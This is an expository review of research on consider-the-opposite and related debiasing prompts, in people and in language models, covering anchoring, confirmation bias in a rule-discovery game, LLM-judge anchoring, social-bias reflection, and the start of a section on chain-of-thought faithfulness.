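They explain anchoring by the examples people retrieve from memory. Suppose someone asks you whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. You consider whether it might cost 40,000, and you think of expensive cars such as a Mercedes or a BMW. Those examples are still in mind when you make your own estimate, and they push it up. Arguing against the anchor should bring other examples to mind, such as cheap small cars, so that the estimate draws on both.

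Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe evidence for the first part of this explanation. People who had compared Germany's average temperature with 20°C were faster to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun", while those who had compared it with 5°C were faster to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow".

The explanation also predicts that contrary reasons will weaken anchoring but supporting reasons will not strengthen it, because people think of those anyway. Chapman and Johnson tested this in 1993 by asking students how likely it was that US troops would be sent to the former Yugoslavia within a year. The students first compared the probability with either 30% or 70%. Some then wrote a reason that supported the anchor, some wrote one against it, and the rest wrote nothing.

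| Reason written | Average after 30% | Average after 70% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 53.5% | 24.0 points |
| Fits the anchor | 28.8% | 46.0% | 17.2 points |
| Goes against the anchor | 35.3% | 41.5% | 6.2 points |

Writing contrary reasons reduced the gap significantly compared with writing nothing, but writing supporting reasons did not. The direct comparison between the two kinds of reason was only marginally significant, so this experiment alone is not strong evidence that the kind of reason matters.

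A second experiment, about the 1996 US presidential election, gave a similar result with an obviously arbitrary anchor, the last two digits of each student's social security number. A 50-point difference in that number went with a difference of about 16 points in the estimates of students who wrote nothing, 14 for those who wrote a supporting reason and 6 for those who wrote a contrary one. The digits have no bearing on an election, although 15% of the students said they were informative.

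To look for the mechanism more directly, Chapman and Johnson also had 24 students set a rent for one apartment after comparing it with a very good or very bad one, and recorded which details the students looked at on a screen. Normally, students spent longer on the features that made the two apartments similar. When the researchers asked which feature differed most, this pattern reversed, and the comparison apartment's effect on the rents fell by about three-quarters.

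This fits the retrieval explanation but does not establish it. The question told students to look for differences, so they changed where they looked partly because they were following the instruction. When Chapman and Johnson adjusted for what students had looked at, the anchoring effect shrank, but not significantly.

### From car mechanics to public managers

Anchoring also affects experts. In a study by Mussweiler and colleagues, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers, each with more than five years' experience. He suggested that it was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks, then asked for their estimate. He also told half of the experts that a friend thought the figure was too low (if it was 2,800) or too high (if it was 5,000), and asked them for reasons the figure might be wrong.

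Without the arguments, the low and high suggestions led to average estimates of 2,520 and 3,563 marks, a gap of 1,043. With the arguments, the estimates were 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347. Among experts who heard the high figure, those who gave more arguments tended to give lower estimates, as one would expect if the content mattered. But this correlation was only marginally significant, and there was no reliable correlation among those who heard the low figure.

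The friend's comment weakens the design because an expert who hears that someone else thinks 5,000 marks is too much gets a second opinion as well as a request for arguments. Mussweiler and colleagues address a related worry, that the experts avoided naming a price far below the customer's for fear of insulting him. They point out that this can't explain why asking for arguments also raised estimates after the low figure. But the friend's opinion could explain that rise as well as the drop after the high figure.

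A much larger test came from Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, an online experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the UK. They made two decisions about an imaginary workplace:

- Set the maximum number of working days for answering emails from citizens, after considering whether it should be above or below 2 or 90 days.
- Rate an employee's performance out of 100, after reading that they had given the same employee 51 or 91 the year before.

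Half the participants first wrote two reasons why the number might be too low or too high. The next table compares the results with those from the earlier experiments.

| Experiment | Judgment | Gap without contrary reasons | Gap with contrary reasons | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and Johnson | Chance of sending troops | 24.0 points | 6.2 points | 74% |
| Mussweiler and colleagues | Value of a car | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
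| Nagtegaal and colleagues | Performance rating | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |
| Nagtegaal and colleagues | Days to answer emails | 20.0 days | 13.8 days | 31% |

In all four cases, contrary reasons reduced anchoring without removing it. The reductions were smaller in the largest study, which had about 300 people per condition, while the car study had 15. Small studies often overestimate effects, so the true reduction may be closer to a third or a half than to two-thirds or more. The tasks also differed, and people answering an online survey may think less about their arguments than a mechanic standing in front of a car.

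Nagtegaal and colleagues also report the changes in standard deviations, which makes the tasks easier to compare. The reasons lowered ratings after the high anchor by 0.76 standard deviations, a large effect, but raised ratings after the low anchor by only 0.23. For emails, the changes were 0.26 after the high anchor and 0.43 after the low one. In an exploratory analysis, managers barely changed their answer after the 90-day anchor (18.8 to 18.0 days), while other employees cut theirs from 25.8 to 19.5 days. Managers started with lower answers, so they may have had less to correct.

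A smaller anchoring gap doesn't necessarily mean better estimates. There is no correct number of days for answering emails, and last year's rating may be a reasonable guide to this year's. An independent expert had estimated that the car would bring 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and cost 4,500 if bought from one. After the high suggestion, arguments lowered the average estimate from 3,563 to 3,130 marks, which is slightly closer to the price for selling to a dealer but further from the price for buying from one.

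### When contrary reasons go too far

Mussweiler and colleagues' second study shows that arguments can shift an estimate as well as correct it. The researchers asked 31 students to estimate the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine, an opposition leader, would be nominated as a candidate. Before estimating, the students compared each chance with 20% or 80%, which the researchers described as random numbers. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, and some listed three that it would not.

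Arguing for a higher or lower figure moved students' estimates in that direction, whichever anchor they had seen. Without arguments, estimates were 0.76 standard deviations higher after the 80% anchor than after the 20% anchor. When students argued against their anchor, estimates were 0.38 standard deviations lower after the 80% anchor than after the 20%. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had only about ten students, but they suggest that three contrary arguments can reverse an anchor's effect.

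Supporting arguments also moved estimates in this study, unlike the single supporting reasons in Chapman and Johnson's experiments. Three arguments may bring out considerations that people would not otherwise have thought of, while one does not. Mussweiler and colleagues acknowledge that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgment less accurate if the person is correcting for an influence that wasn't there.

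Listing thoughts without arguing against anything can strengthen a bias. Chapman and Johnson had some students list five to ten things they did that improved their health and five to ten that threatened it, while others made similar lists about avoiding crime. The students later saw a high or low anchor and estimated how many Americans would die of heart disease or cancer in the next ten years. The anchor had more influence on those who had written about health. On a similar question about crime, the difference was in the same direction but not significant.

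Chapman and Johnson's explanation is that the lists brought more material to mind, and the anchor then drew people's attention to the parts that fitted it. An open-ended list of assumptions could have the same effect, since people would be listing what a judgment depends on rather than reasons it might be wrong. This is only an analogy, because their experiment did not test listing assumptions.

The number of alternatives people list can matter too. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. Participants listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, while those who listed ten found the task difficult and showed more bias, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that few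 other outcomes were possible.

A follow-up supports this explanation. In Sanna and Schwarz's *Debiasing the hindsight bias* (2003), people listed 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have ended differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, unless people attributed the difficulty of the task to their own lack of knowledge. People who listed 12 struggled with the same task whether or not they made this attribution, so the contrary thoughts alone can't explain the result, and how people interpreted the difficulty also mattered.

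These results are consistent with the benefit of listing "all" reasons in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, because participants there wrote only about three reasons per question on average and could stop when they ran out. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for two reasons partly because people in informal trials found the third one harder.

Asking for contrary reasons also doesn't always improve professional judgments. When researchers asked lawyers for reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, the lawyers' predictions became no better calibrated. Lawyers may already have considered the weaknesses of a case, or may easily dismiss reasons that conflict with a goal they are working toward.

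### Keeping both estimates

People who consider the opposite normally replace their first judgment with a new one. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) proposed averaging the two instead. After making an estimate, a person assumes it is wrong, considers which of their assumptions could be mistaken and what that implies, and makes a second estimate. This procedure is one of the closest human parallels to telling a model to question its assumptions.

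Suppose an event happened in 1850 and someone guesses 1820. They then realise they may have assumed too early a date for a technology involved, and make a second guess of 1870. The first guess is 30 years too early and the second is 20 years too late, but their average, 1845, is off by only 5 years.

Averaging works best when the two errors point in opposite directions, but the second guess doesn't have to be good. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the two guesses, with a minus sign for a guess that is too early. The average is closer to the truth than the first guess if

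$$\left|\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right| < |e_1|, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad -3 < \frac{e_2}{e_1} < 1$$

In the example, any second guess between 1820 and 1940 gives an average closer to the right date than the first guess. A second guess of 1930 is 80 years off, but the average, 1875, is only 25 years off. If the second guess is 1800, the average is 1810, which is worse than the first guess. And if the person works out the right date the second time, averaging makes the answer 15 years off.

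Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on dates of historical events. One group assumed that their first estimates were wrong before making new ones. Another group just estimated again, which is the human equivalent of sampling a model a second time as a control. Averaging each person's two estimates improved accuracy more in the first group.

White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the data and disputed this. People who simply estimate again often repeat their first answer, which leaves the average unchanged. Using measures of accuracy that don't depend on how often people repeat themselves, White and Antonakis found that these people improved as much as those who questioned their first guess. Averaging two guesses from one person can help, but it is uncertain whether questioning the first guess adds much beyond simply guessing again. Part of the benefit may come from getting people to give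 a different answer at all.

### Assumption lists in planning and intelligence work

Planners and intelligence analysts use methods that look more like the assumption lists people request from language models. Mason and Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing in the 1970s and 1980s for business and policy problems. Groups that favour different strategies list what each strategy assumes about the people it affects. They rank the assumptions by importance and certainty, debate the most important ones, and try to agree on a plan.

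In devil's advocacy, a simpler method, one person or subgroup has the job of attacking the proposed plan, including its assumptions. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists it alongside Koriat and colleagues' method as a way to reduce overconfidence, citing Schwenk and Cosier (1980).

Researchers have tested devil's advocacy and a debate method close to Mason and Mitroff's. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared three ways for groups to work on a strategic decision:

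- Devil's advocacy, in which one side criticises the other's plan.
- Dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions.
- Consensus, in which the group discusses the problem and agrees on a plan.

Both methods that forced disagreement led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. The experiment compares whole procedures, so it can't show what effect listing assumptions has without the debate. The quality of a recommendation is also a matter of judgment, unlike the answer to a factual question.

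An assigned critic may be less useful than one who sincerely disagrees. In experiments that Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in others than people playing devil's advocate did.

Intelligence analysts use a method called the key assumptions check. According to *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a US government manual, analysts write down their current conclusion and all of its premises, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and under what conditions it might fail. They keep only the premises that the conclusion needs and consider what new information would undermine them.

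The manual illustrates the method with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC. Early theories held that the sniper was a white man acting alone and driving a white van. The attackers turned out to be two Black males in a blue car. Writing down those assumptions might have led investigators to question them sooner, but the important assumptions in a case are easy to pick out once the answer is known.

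The evidence for the key assumptions check comes mainly from professional practice and examples like this one. Experiments on analysts' structured techniques have mostly tested a different method, in which analysts compare the evidence for several competing hypotheses. A direct test would give analysts the same evidence, have half of them check their assumptions while the rest spend the same time reviewing their work, and compare both groups' conclusions with what happened.

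### A chatbot that asks people to reflect

A chatbot can also prompt a person to reflect. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and US in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no chatbot, and another could choose to consult one. Two more groups had to send it at least one message before answering. The chatbot gave one of these groups ordinary advice. It encouraged the other to think through the problem and had instructions not to tell them the answer.

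Ordinary advice had a clearer effect than the reflective chatbot on two common biases. In one problem, people had paid for a hotel meeting room when a better room became available for free. Without a chatbot, the share who stuck with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher when they had paid $300 rather than $30. Required advice reduced this gap to 16 points, while the reflective chatbot had no significant effect.

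In the other problem, people imagined being taxi drivers who took the more reliable route to the airport. Without a chatbot, the share who would choose the less reliable route next time was 32 percentage points higher if the journey had gone badly. With required advice, the difference was 10 points, significantly smaller than with the reflective chatbot.

The reflective chatbot did affect people's judgments on a moral problem. People judged whether it was acceptable to switch a runaway train onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and then whether it was acceptable to push someone in front of a train to save five. The gap between the two approval rates was significantly smaller with the reflective chatbot than without a chatbot. BIT suggests the chatbot made people notice what the two cases have in common. Their judgments became more consistent, but not necessarily better,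 since many philosophers think the two cases are morally different.

Dropout seriously weakens these comparisons. Only 65% of the people assigned to the reflective chatbot finished the study, compared with 94% of those without a chatbot, and the people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI. The conversations also differed in both content and style, because the ordinary chatbot could recommend an option. None of the chatbots had a detectable effect on how people answered later problems alone, including a new one about money already spent.

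## Do consider-the-opposite prompts reduce bias in models?

Consider-the-opposite prompts can reduce bias in models. The clearest success comes from a game in which such prompts led models to gather different evidence. When models could only judge the information they were given, similar instructions reduced some biases, left others unchanged and made a few worse. Some of the studies also did not test whether considering the opposite helped more than any other request to think again.

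### A game that rewards looking for counterexamples

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a game that the psychologist Peter Wason ran with 29 people in 1960. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It never learns whether its guesses are right.

In one sample game, the hidden rule was that all three numbers are even, and the opening example was 12, −36, −36. The model guessed that the second and third numbers had to be equal, then tested 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6. Both fit the hidden rule, so the model kept its guess. But both also fit the guess, so the tests couldn't show which rule was right.

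In another sample game, the model made the same first guess but tested 2, 4, 6. These numbers also fit the rule, even though the second and third differ, so the guess was wrong. The model switched to "all three numbers are even" and tested 2, 4, 5, which did not fit, as expected if the new guess was right.

Jhaveri and colleagues call a test compatible if the numbers fit the model's current guess and incompatible if they don't. Their measure of confirmation bias is

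$$I{:}C = \frac{\text{number of incompatible tests}}{\text{number of compatible tests}}$$

A low ratio means the model mostly tests numbers that fit its guess. In Wason's study, people whose first announced rule was correct had an average ratio of 1.79, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. With the ordinary prompt, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B had a ratio of 0.14, or about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones.

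The researchers then tried two instructions from research on people:

- **Think in opposites:** pick a feature of the example, imagine three numbers that are opposite in that respect, and test them.
- **Dual goal:** find one rule for sets of numbers called DAX, which fit the hidden rule, and another for sets called MED, which don't. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of yes or no.

The second sample game used the dual-goal version. Neither instruction requires written reasons why the guess could be wrong, so both are looser than a standard consider-the-opposite prompt, but they have the same purpose.

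### Help for reasoning models, mixed results for others

The table shows how often models found the rule, averaged over the models in each group. Three Qwen3 models are in both groups because the researchers tested them with reasoning on and off.

| Models | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

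Jhaveri and colleagues summarise their results as a rise in success rate from 42% to 56%, but this is an average over the two instructions and covers only the models with reasoning. Without reasoning, thinking in opposites helped a little, and the dual goal made results worse. The worst case was Qwen3-32B, which fell from 33% to 10% with the dual goal. All of its remaining successes were first guesses, made before it had tested anything. With reasoning on, the same model rose from 41% to 60%.

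The required format may explain much of this contrast. Each reply could contain only a guess or a test, so models without reasoning averaged 6 to 24 tokens per turn and had almost no room to work out what an opposite would be. The reasoning models could write thousands of tokens before replying.

However, longer reasoning can't explain all of the improvement. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 34% with the ordinary prompt to 58% with the dual goal, even though it wrote nearly the same amount per turn (about 1,180 and 1,190 tokens, respectively).

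The two instructions also helped with different rules. These are averages for the six models with reasoning.

| What the rule was about | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, such as "descending" | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even numbers | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive and negative numbers | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Number properties, such as "all primes" | 65% | 71% | 57% |

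Thinking in opposites helped with every kind of rule. The dual goal greatly improved success on rules about positive and negative numbers but slightly lowered it on rules about number properties.

Incompatible tests aren't always the most informative. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that a compatible test can also refute a guess if the true rule is narrower. If a model guesses "all even" and the true rule is "all multiples of four", testing 2, 6, 10 will expose the mistake. Most of the rules in this experiment were broad, which favours looking for counterexamples. A higher ratio also isn't the only way to do better, since turning reasoning on raised the success of all three Qwen3 models but lowered their ratios.

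### Why the extra evidence matters

In this game, the instruction changes which numbers the model tests, and the feedback on those tests gives the model new information. The improvement is therefore closer to running a software test than to intrinsic self-correction. It shows that a prompt can lead a model to choose better tests, but not that considering the opposite makes a model evaluate the same facts more fairly.

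The main experiment also had no placebo instruction. A prompt of similar length that told the model to choose its tests carefully would show how much of the gain came from looking for opposites.

The result carried over to a second task, in which the model places different combinations of objects on a machine to work out which ones switch it on. Thinking in opposites raised success by 9 points for models with reasoning and had almost no effect on the others. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 57% to 86% with reasoning on and fell from 64% to 56% with it off.

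Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to test opposites without being prompted. They recorded the tests that Qwen3-32B chose when told to think in opposites, then trained the same model to make those choices with the ordinary prompt. The trained model found 64% of the number rules, up from 41%, and its success on the machine task rose from 57% to 77%.

Qwen3-8B, a smaller model trained in this way, also did better at maths when it could retry. With up to six attempts, it solved 60% of a set of competition problems, compared with 33% before training. But the experimenters told it whenever an answer was wrong, so this wasn't intrinsic self-correction.

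### Scores that influence later scores

Anchoring is a harder test because there is usually no new evidence to collect. It can arise in practice when companies use a model to grade text and the prompt includes an earlier grade. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also saw a note that called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark of 4.

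Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when given the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

Neither asking for a chain of thought nor warning the model to disregard the note reduced the overall effect. The researchers tested these remedies on numerical scores with only one model on one task, so the result may not apply widely. In a separate experiment on a company's classification data, the warning did reduce the harm to accuracy.

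These results provide little evidence about whether considering the opposite reduces bias, because neither remedy involved prompting the model for reasons why the earlier score might be wrong. Warnings alone don't prevent anchoring in people either.

The models may also have been responding to the presence of the note rather than the specific number in it. In selected cases examined more closely, adding the note shifted the scores a lot, but changing the earlier score within the failing range made little further difference. This pattern was clearest with GPT-4.1. In ordinary anchoring, a higher number produces a higher estimate. Here, the model may have inferred from the note that the text had already failed once and marked it down for that. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt avoids the problem without relying on the model to ignore it.

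### When it makes sense to use the anchor

It is sometimes reasonable for a number in the prompt to influence the answer. For example, a user might invent a company, ask whether more or less than 80% of its staff will adopt some new software, and then ask for an exact estimate. The model has no other information about the company, so the 80% figure may be the only clue to what the user has in mind, and people usually have a reason for mentioning a number.

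A simple formula shows how much weight the clue deserves. Let $\mu$ be the model's own guess and $\sigma$ its uncertainty about that guess. Let $a$ be the number in the prompt and $\tau$ the uncertainty about how well it indicates the truth. If the two sources are independent and their errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

$$(1-w)\mu + wa, \quad \text{where} \quad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

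If the model's estimate would otherwise be 40%, and both uncertainties are 20 points, then $w$ is one half and the best estimate is 60%. If the model's own uncertainty is only about 2 points, $w$ is about 0.01 and the estimate barely moves. A randomly generated number carries no information, so $w$ should be zero.

The model judging text in the previous experiment wasn't told that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine earlier score could have been useful. Using the scores therefore wasn't necessarily unreasonable given what the model had been told, but they still damaged the system because its designers wanted independent judgments.

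Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, separated these cases by asking about real quantities and attributing the same anchor either to a reliable source or to an unrelated random number generator. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. The measure was

$$\frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

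A score of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that the estimate moved in full proportion to it. With random anchors, which should not affect the estimate, the small model Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are much newer and stronger, had small average scores.

When the models were asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 0.34, but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20. A prompt that reduces bias in a strongly biased model may therefore increase it in a model that had little.

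### Thinking longer and restating the numbers

If anchoring comes from a hasty first impression, more reasoning should weaken it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models from four families, using 30 scenarios that covered six biases. Each scenario had one version with a trigger, such as an anchor, and one without. The bias score was the average difference between answers to the two versions, as a fraction of the answer scale. A positive score meant that the trigger shifted answers in the direction typical of people.

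Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and bias did not reliably drop when a model reasoned for longer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the clearest test because Kraishan could switch its reasoning off and then raise the limit on reasoning length. Its average reasoning length rose from zero to about 620 tokens, but its overall bias stayed about the same. Some other models ignored the limits, so Kraishan couldn't test very short or very long reasoning on all of them.

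Of the six biases, only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in humans, with an average shift of 16% of the scale. Kraishan also tried adding one line telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This instruction resembles assumption elicitation more than considering the opposite, since the model writes down a possible influence without arguing against it.

Restating the numbers reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average, and the result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Kraishan suggests that the prompt line asking for this restatement reduced anchoring when longer reasoning could not. That is possible, but the effect is too small and uncertain to establish that restating works better than reasoning. The comparison prompt had no such line, so it is also unclear whether restating the numbers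 matters more than restating other details, such as the names in the scenario.

### Correcting a bias the model doesn't have

Borrowing prompts from research on people assumes that models make the same mistakes. In Kraishan's experiment, all seven models showed four of the other five biases in the opposite direction from people, although with five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically reliable only for framing. People tend to take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses rather than gains, but these models took fewer. An instruction designed to counteract the human tendency could push such a model further from a neutral answer.

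Jhang's experiments on hindsight suggest that telling models to disregard information can make them overcorrect. Jhang gave models a description of an everyday situation and asked them to estimate how likely a particular outcome was. In another condition, Jhang also told them that the outcome had happened, but asked them to ignore this and estimate its probability from the situation alone.

In four newer model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the second estimate was lower on average, whereas hindsight bias would have raised it. The instruction to set the outcome aside was probably part of the reason, because Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.9 points when Jhang removed it. Jhang cautions that other features of the task, such as the wording of the question or the models' familiarity with the published scenarios, could also have contributed.

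In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested debiasing prompts on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The prompts had mixed results across four families of bias.

| Family of bias | What the researchers measured | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Response, such as favouring the first option | Independence from option order | +40.5 |
| Social, such as relying on stereotypes | Accuracy | +5.9 |
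| Information processing, such as being swayed by presentation | Accuracy | −1.1 |
| Judgment, such as anchoring | Accuracy | −4.4 |

The 40.5-point gain on response biases is hard to interpret. The researchers calculated each effect by subtracting the score in a "biased" condition from the score in a "neutral" one. If the biased condition encouraged the bias, some of the gain would come from removing that encouragement rather than from improving on an ordinary prompt.

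The measure of independence from option order is also flawed. It equals $1 - 2|p - 0.5|$, where $p$ is how often the model picks the first option, so a model gets the maximum score of 1 if it picks the first option half the time. But many of the questions had more than two options, and someone choosing at random would pick the first only 36.8% of the time and score about 0.74. A model with the maximum score therefore favours the first option.

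One plausible reason response biases are easier to correct is that a model that favours the first option can follow an instruction to disregard the order without knowing anything else about the question. To correct a biased probability, it has to work out which way to move the estimate and how far. On the judgment questions, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the biasing trigger, so an overcorrection counted as an error.

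Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activations without asking it to write anything. Steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It barely affected Llama's scores on other tests but lowered Qwen's by as much as 19 points when it targeted judgment bias.

### Asking "Could you be wrong?"

The simplest prompt of this kind is a short follow-up question. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) demonstrates it by example, mainly with GPT-4o. In one chat, the model had to match words with either Sara or John. It matched "home", "children" and "wedding" with Sara and "management", "salary" and "career" with John. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list.

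In another chat, the model answered a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that researchers had made up. After the follow-up question, it wrote that the disorder appeared to be fictional.

A third example concerned the claim that having too many choices makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied. The model first gave the popular account with supporting evidence. It did not mention that the finding was disputed until after the follow-up. A review of 50 experiments had found an average effect close to zero.

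Hills ran each example more than ten times and found similar responses, with comparable results from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The examples show that a follow-up can bring out useful information the first reply omitted, but not how often the question improves an answer. In the first chat, the model criticised its list but didn't change it.

All three examples began with an answer that contained an error or left out something important. A fair test would also ask the question after good answers, because a model that replies "Yes, I could be wrong" every time may sound thoughtful without being any better at recognising its mistakes. A neutral follow-up such as "Tell me more" would also be a useful comparison, since it too might have brought up the evidence against the choice effect.

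Hills also cites Herzog and Hertwig's experiment and says questioning a first guess helped about ten times as much as guessing again, but White and Antonakis's reanalysis makes that comparison much less certain.

### Different reflections, similar results

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, tested reflection on social bias more systematically. They turned five techniques that help people reduce prejudice into instructions for models, each with three steps:

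- **Stereotype replacement:** notice a stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it.
- **Counter-stereotypical imaging:** imagine a person who contradicts the stereotype and add concrete details.
- **Individuation:** focus on the person's own traits and circumstances instead of their group.
- **Perspective taking:** imagine the situation from the point of view of the person being stereotyped.
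- **Positive contact:** recall a good interaction with someone from the group and use it to challenge the stereotype.

The second technique is the closest to considering the opposite. The researchers presented the techniques as examples in the prompt, as training data, or as instructions for revising a first answer. They tested three models on five bias benchmarks and compared the results with those of the unmodified models and eleven other debiasing methods.

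On every model, guided revision alone and guided revision combined with training had the two best average ranks. Training alone produced smaller and less consistent improvements. Accuracy on separate science and common-sense questions did not fall.

The researchers compared the five techniques on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, where all five performed almost equally well. Counter-stereotypical imaging and positive contact were slightly ahead. Positive contact worked even though a language model has no past meetings to recall and has to make one up, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on the reflection describing a real experience.

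The improvement may not depend much on the particular line of thought either. Raj and colleagues attribute it to the "cognitive framing as a whole". But all five techniques treat a stereotype as something to overcome and lead toward a fairer response. Their similar results suggest that the choice among them matters little, but don't show that irrelevant text would work as well.

A second pass might have helped even without the techniques. To find out, an experimenter could compare guided revision with a plain instruction to review the answer and with a general reminder to avoid stereotypes. If all three did equally well, the detailed steps would be unnecessary.

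Two of the benchmarks present pairs of sentences, and the ideal result is to prefer the stereotyped sentence exactly half the time. A model that chose at random would therefore look perfectly unbiased, so better scores on these benchmarks don't necessarily mean less bias. The separate accuracy tests make it unlikely that revision made the models random in general, but they don't rule out less meaningful choices on the bias questions. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have become better at producing answers that score well.

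### Several estimates from one model

Averaging two guesses can improve a person's estimate, so asking a model for several estimates might help too. In Jhang's study, GPT-6.1 Sol had to estimate the probability that Tomasz, described as a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of the birds he sees, both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. It answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

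The five estimates added almost nothing here because they were variations on a single judgment. The model writes them in one reply, so each can depend on those before it. If $n$ estimates each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

Averaging five independent estimates reduces the variance by 80%, but only by 8% if the estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If all the estimates are too high by the same amount, averaging doesn't correct that error.

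In a later experiment, published in November 2026, Jhang gave four other models two kinds of problem with exact answers. One kind required updating a probability from new evidence. The other gave either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall success rate. For example, if 60% of people are in a group with a 35% success rate and 40% are in a group with a 55% success rate, the overall success rate is 43%. The answer should be the same if the problem gives failure rates of 65% and 45% instead.

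The table shows the average errors in percentage points. The last row is the difference between the answers to the success and failure versions, which should be zero.

| Measure | One direct estimate | Chain of thought | Several estimates | Several weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in updating a probability | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error in the overall success rate | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
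| Difference between success and failure versions | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights as well as estimates raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. Almost all of this increase came from the models producing worse estimates when they were also asked for weights, not from using the weights to combine them. When Jhang averaged the estimates from the same replies without the weights, each measure changed by less than 0.07 points.

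Making several estimates worked much better than making one direct estimate on the group problems, even with weights, but worse on updating probabilities. Plain chain of thought did best on all three measures. These are arithmetic problems, so working through the calculation helps. None of the prompts asked the model why its first estimate might be wrong, so the experiment tested averaging without the questioning that Herzog and Hertwig added to it.

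Asking for a range of estimates can also create unwarranted doubt. In another of Jhang's tests, a model learned that an event had happened and then said how likely it was, so the right answer was close to 100%. Compared with asking for a single estimate, asking for five weighted estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 10 points further from certainty and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer to it.

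## Does the written reasoning determine the answer?

Sometimes it does. When a model has to work something out, changing its written reasoning often changes its answer. When the question is easy, the model may have the answer before it has written much, and the rest of the reasoning makes little difference. Researchers tell these cases apart by altering the text or looking inside the model, and checking what happens to the answer. These tests help show whether the content of a reflection caused a change in the answer.

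### Cutting the reasoning short

Most tests that edit reasoning text go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter chat model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought for each question. They then cut each chain before its first sentence, which removed all the reasoning, and again after every sentence. After each cut, the model had to answer immediately.

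If removing written reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the removed text wasn't necessary for that answer. The model might still have used it, since reasoning that confirms an answer also leaves it unchanged. If the answer changes, the text provided something necessary, but that could be its content, the extra computation or just a familiar format.

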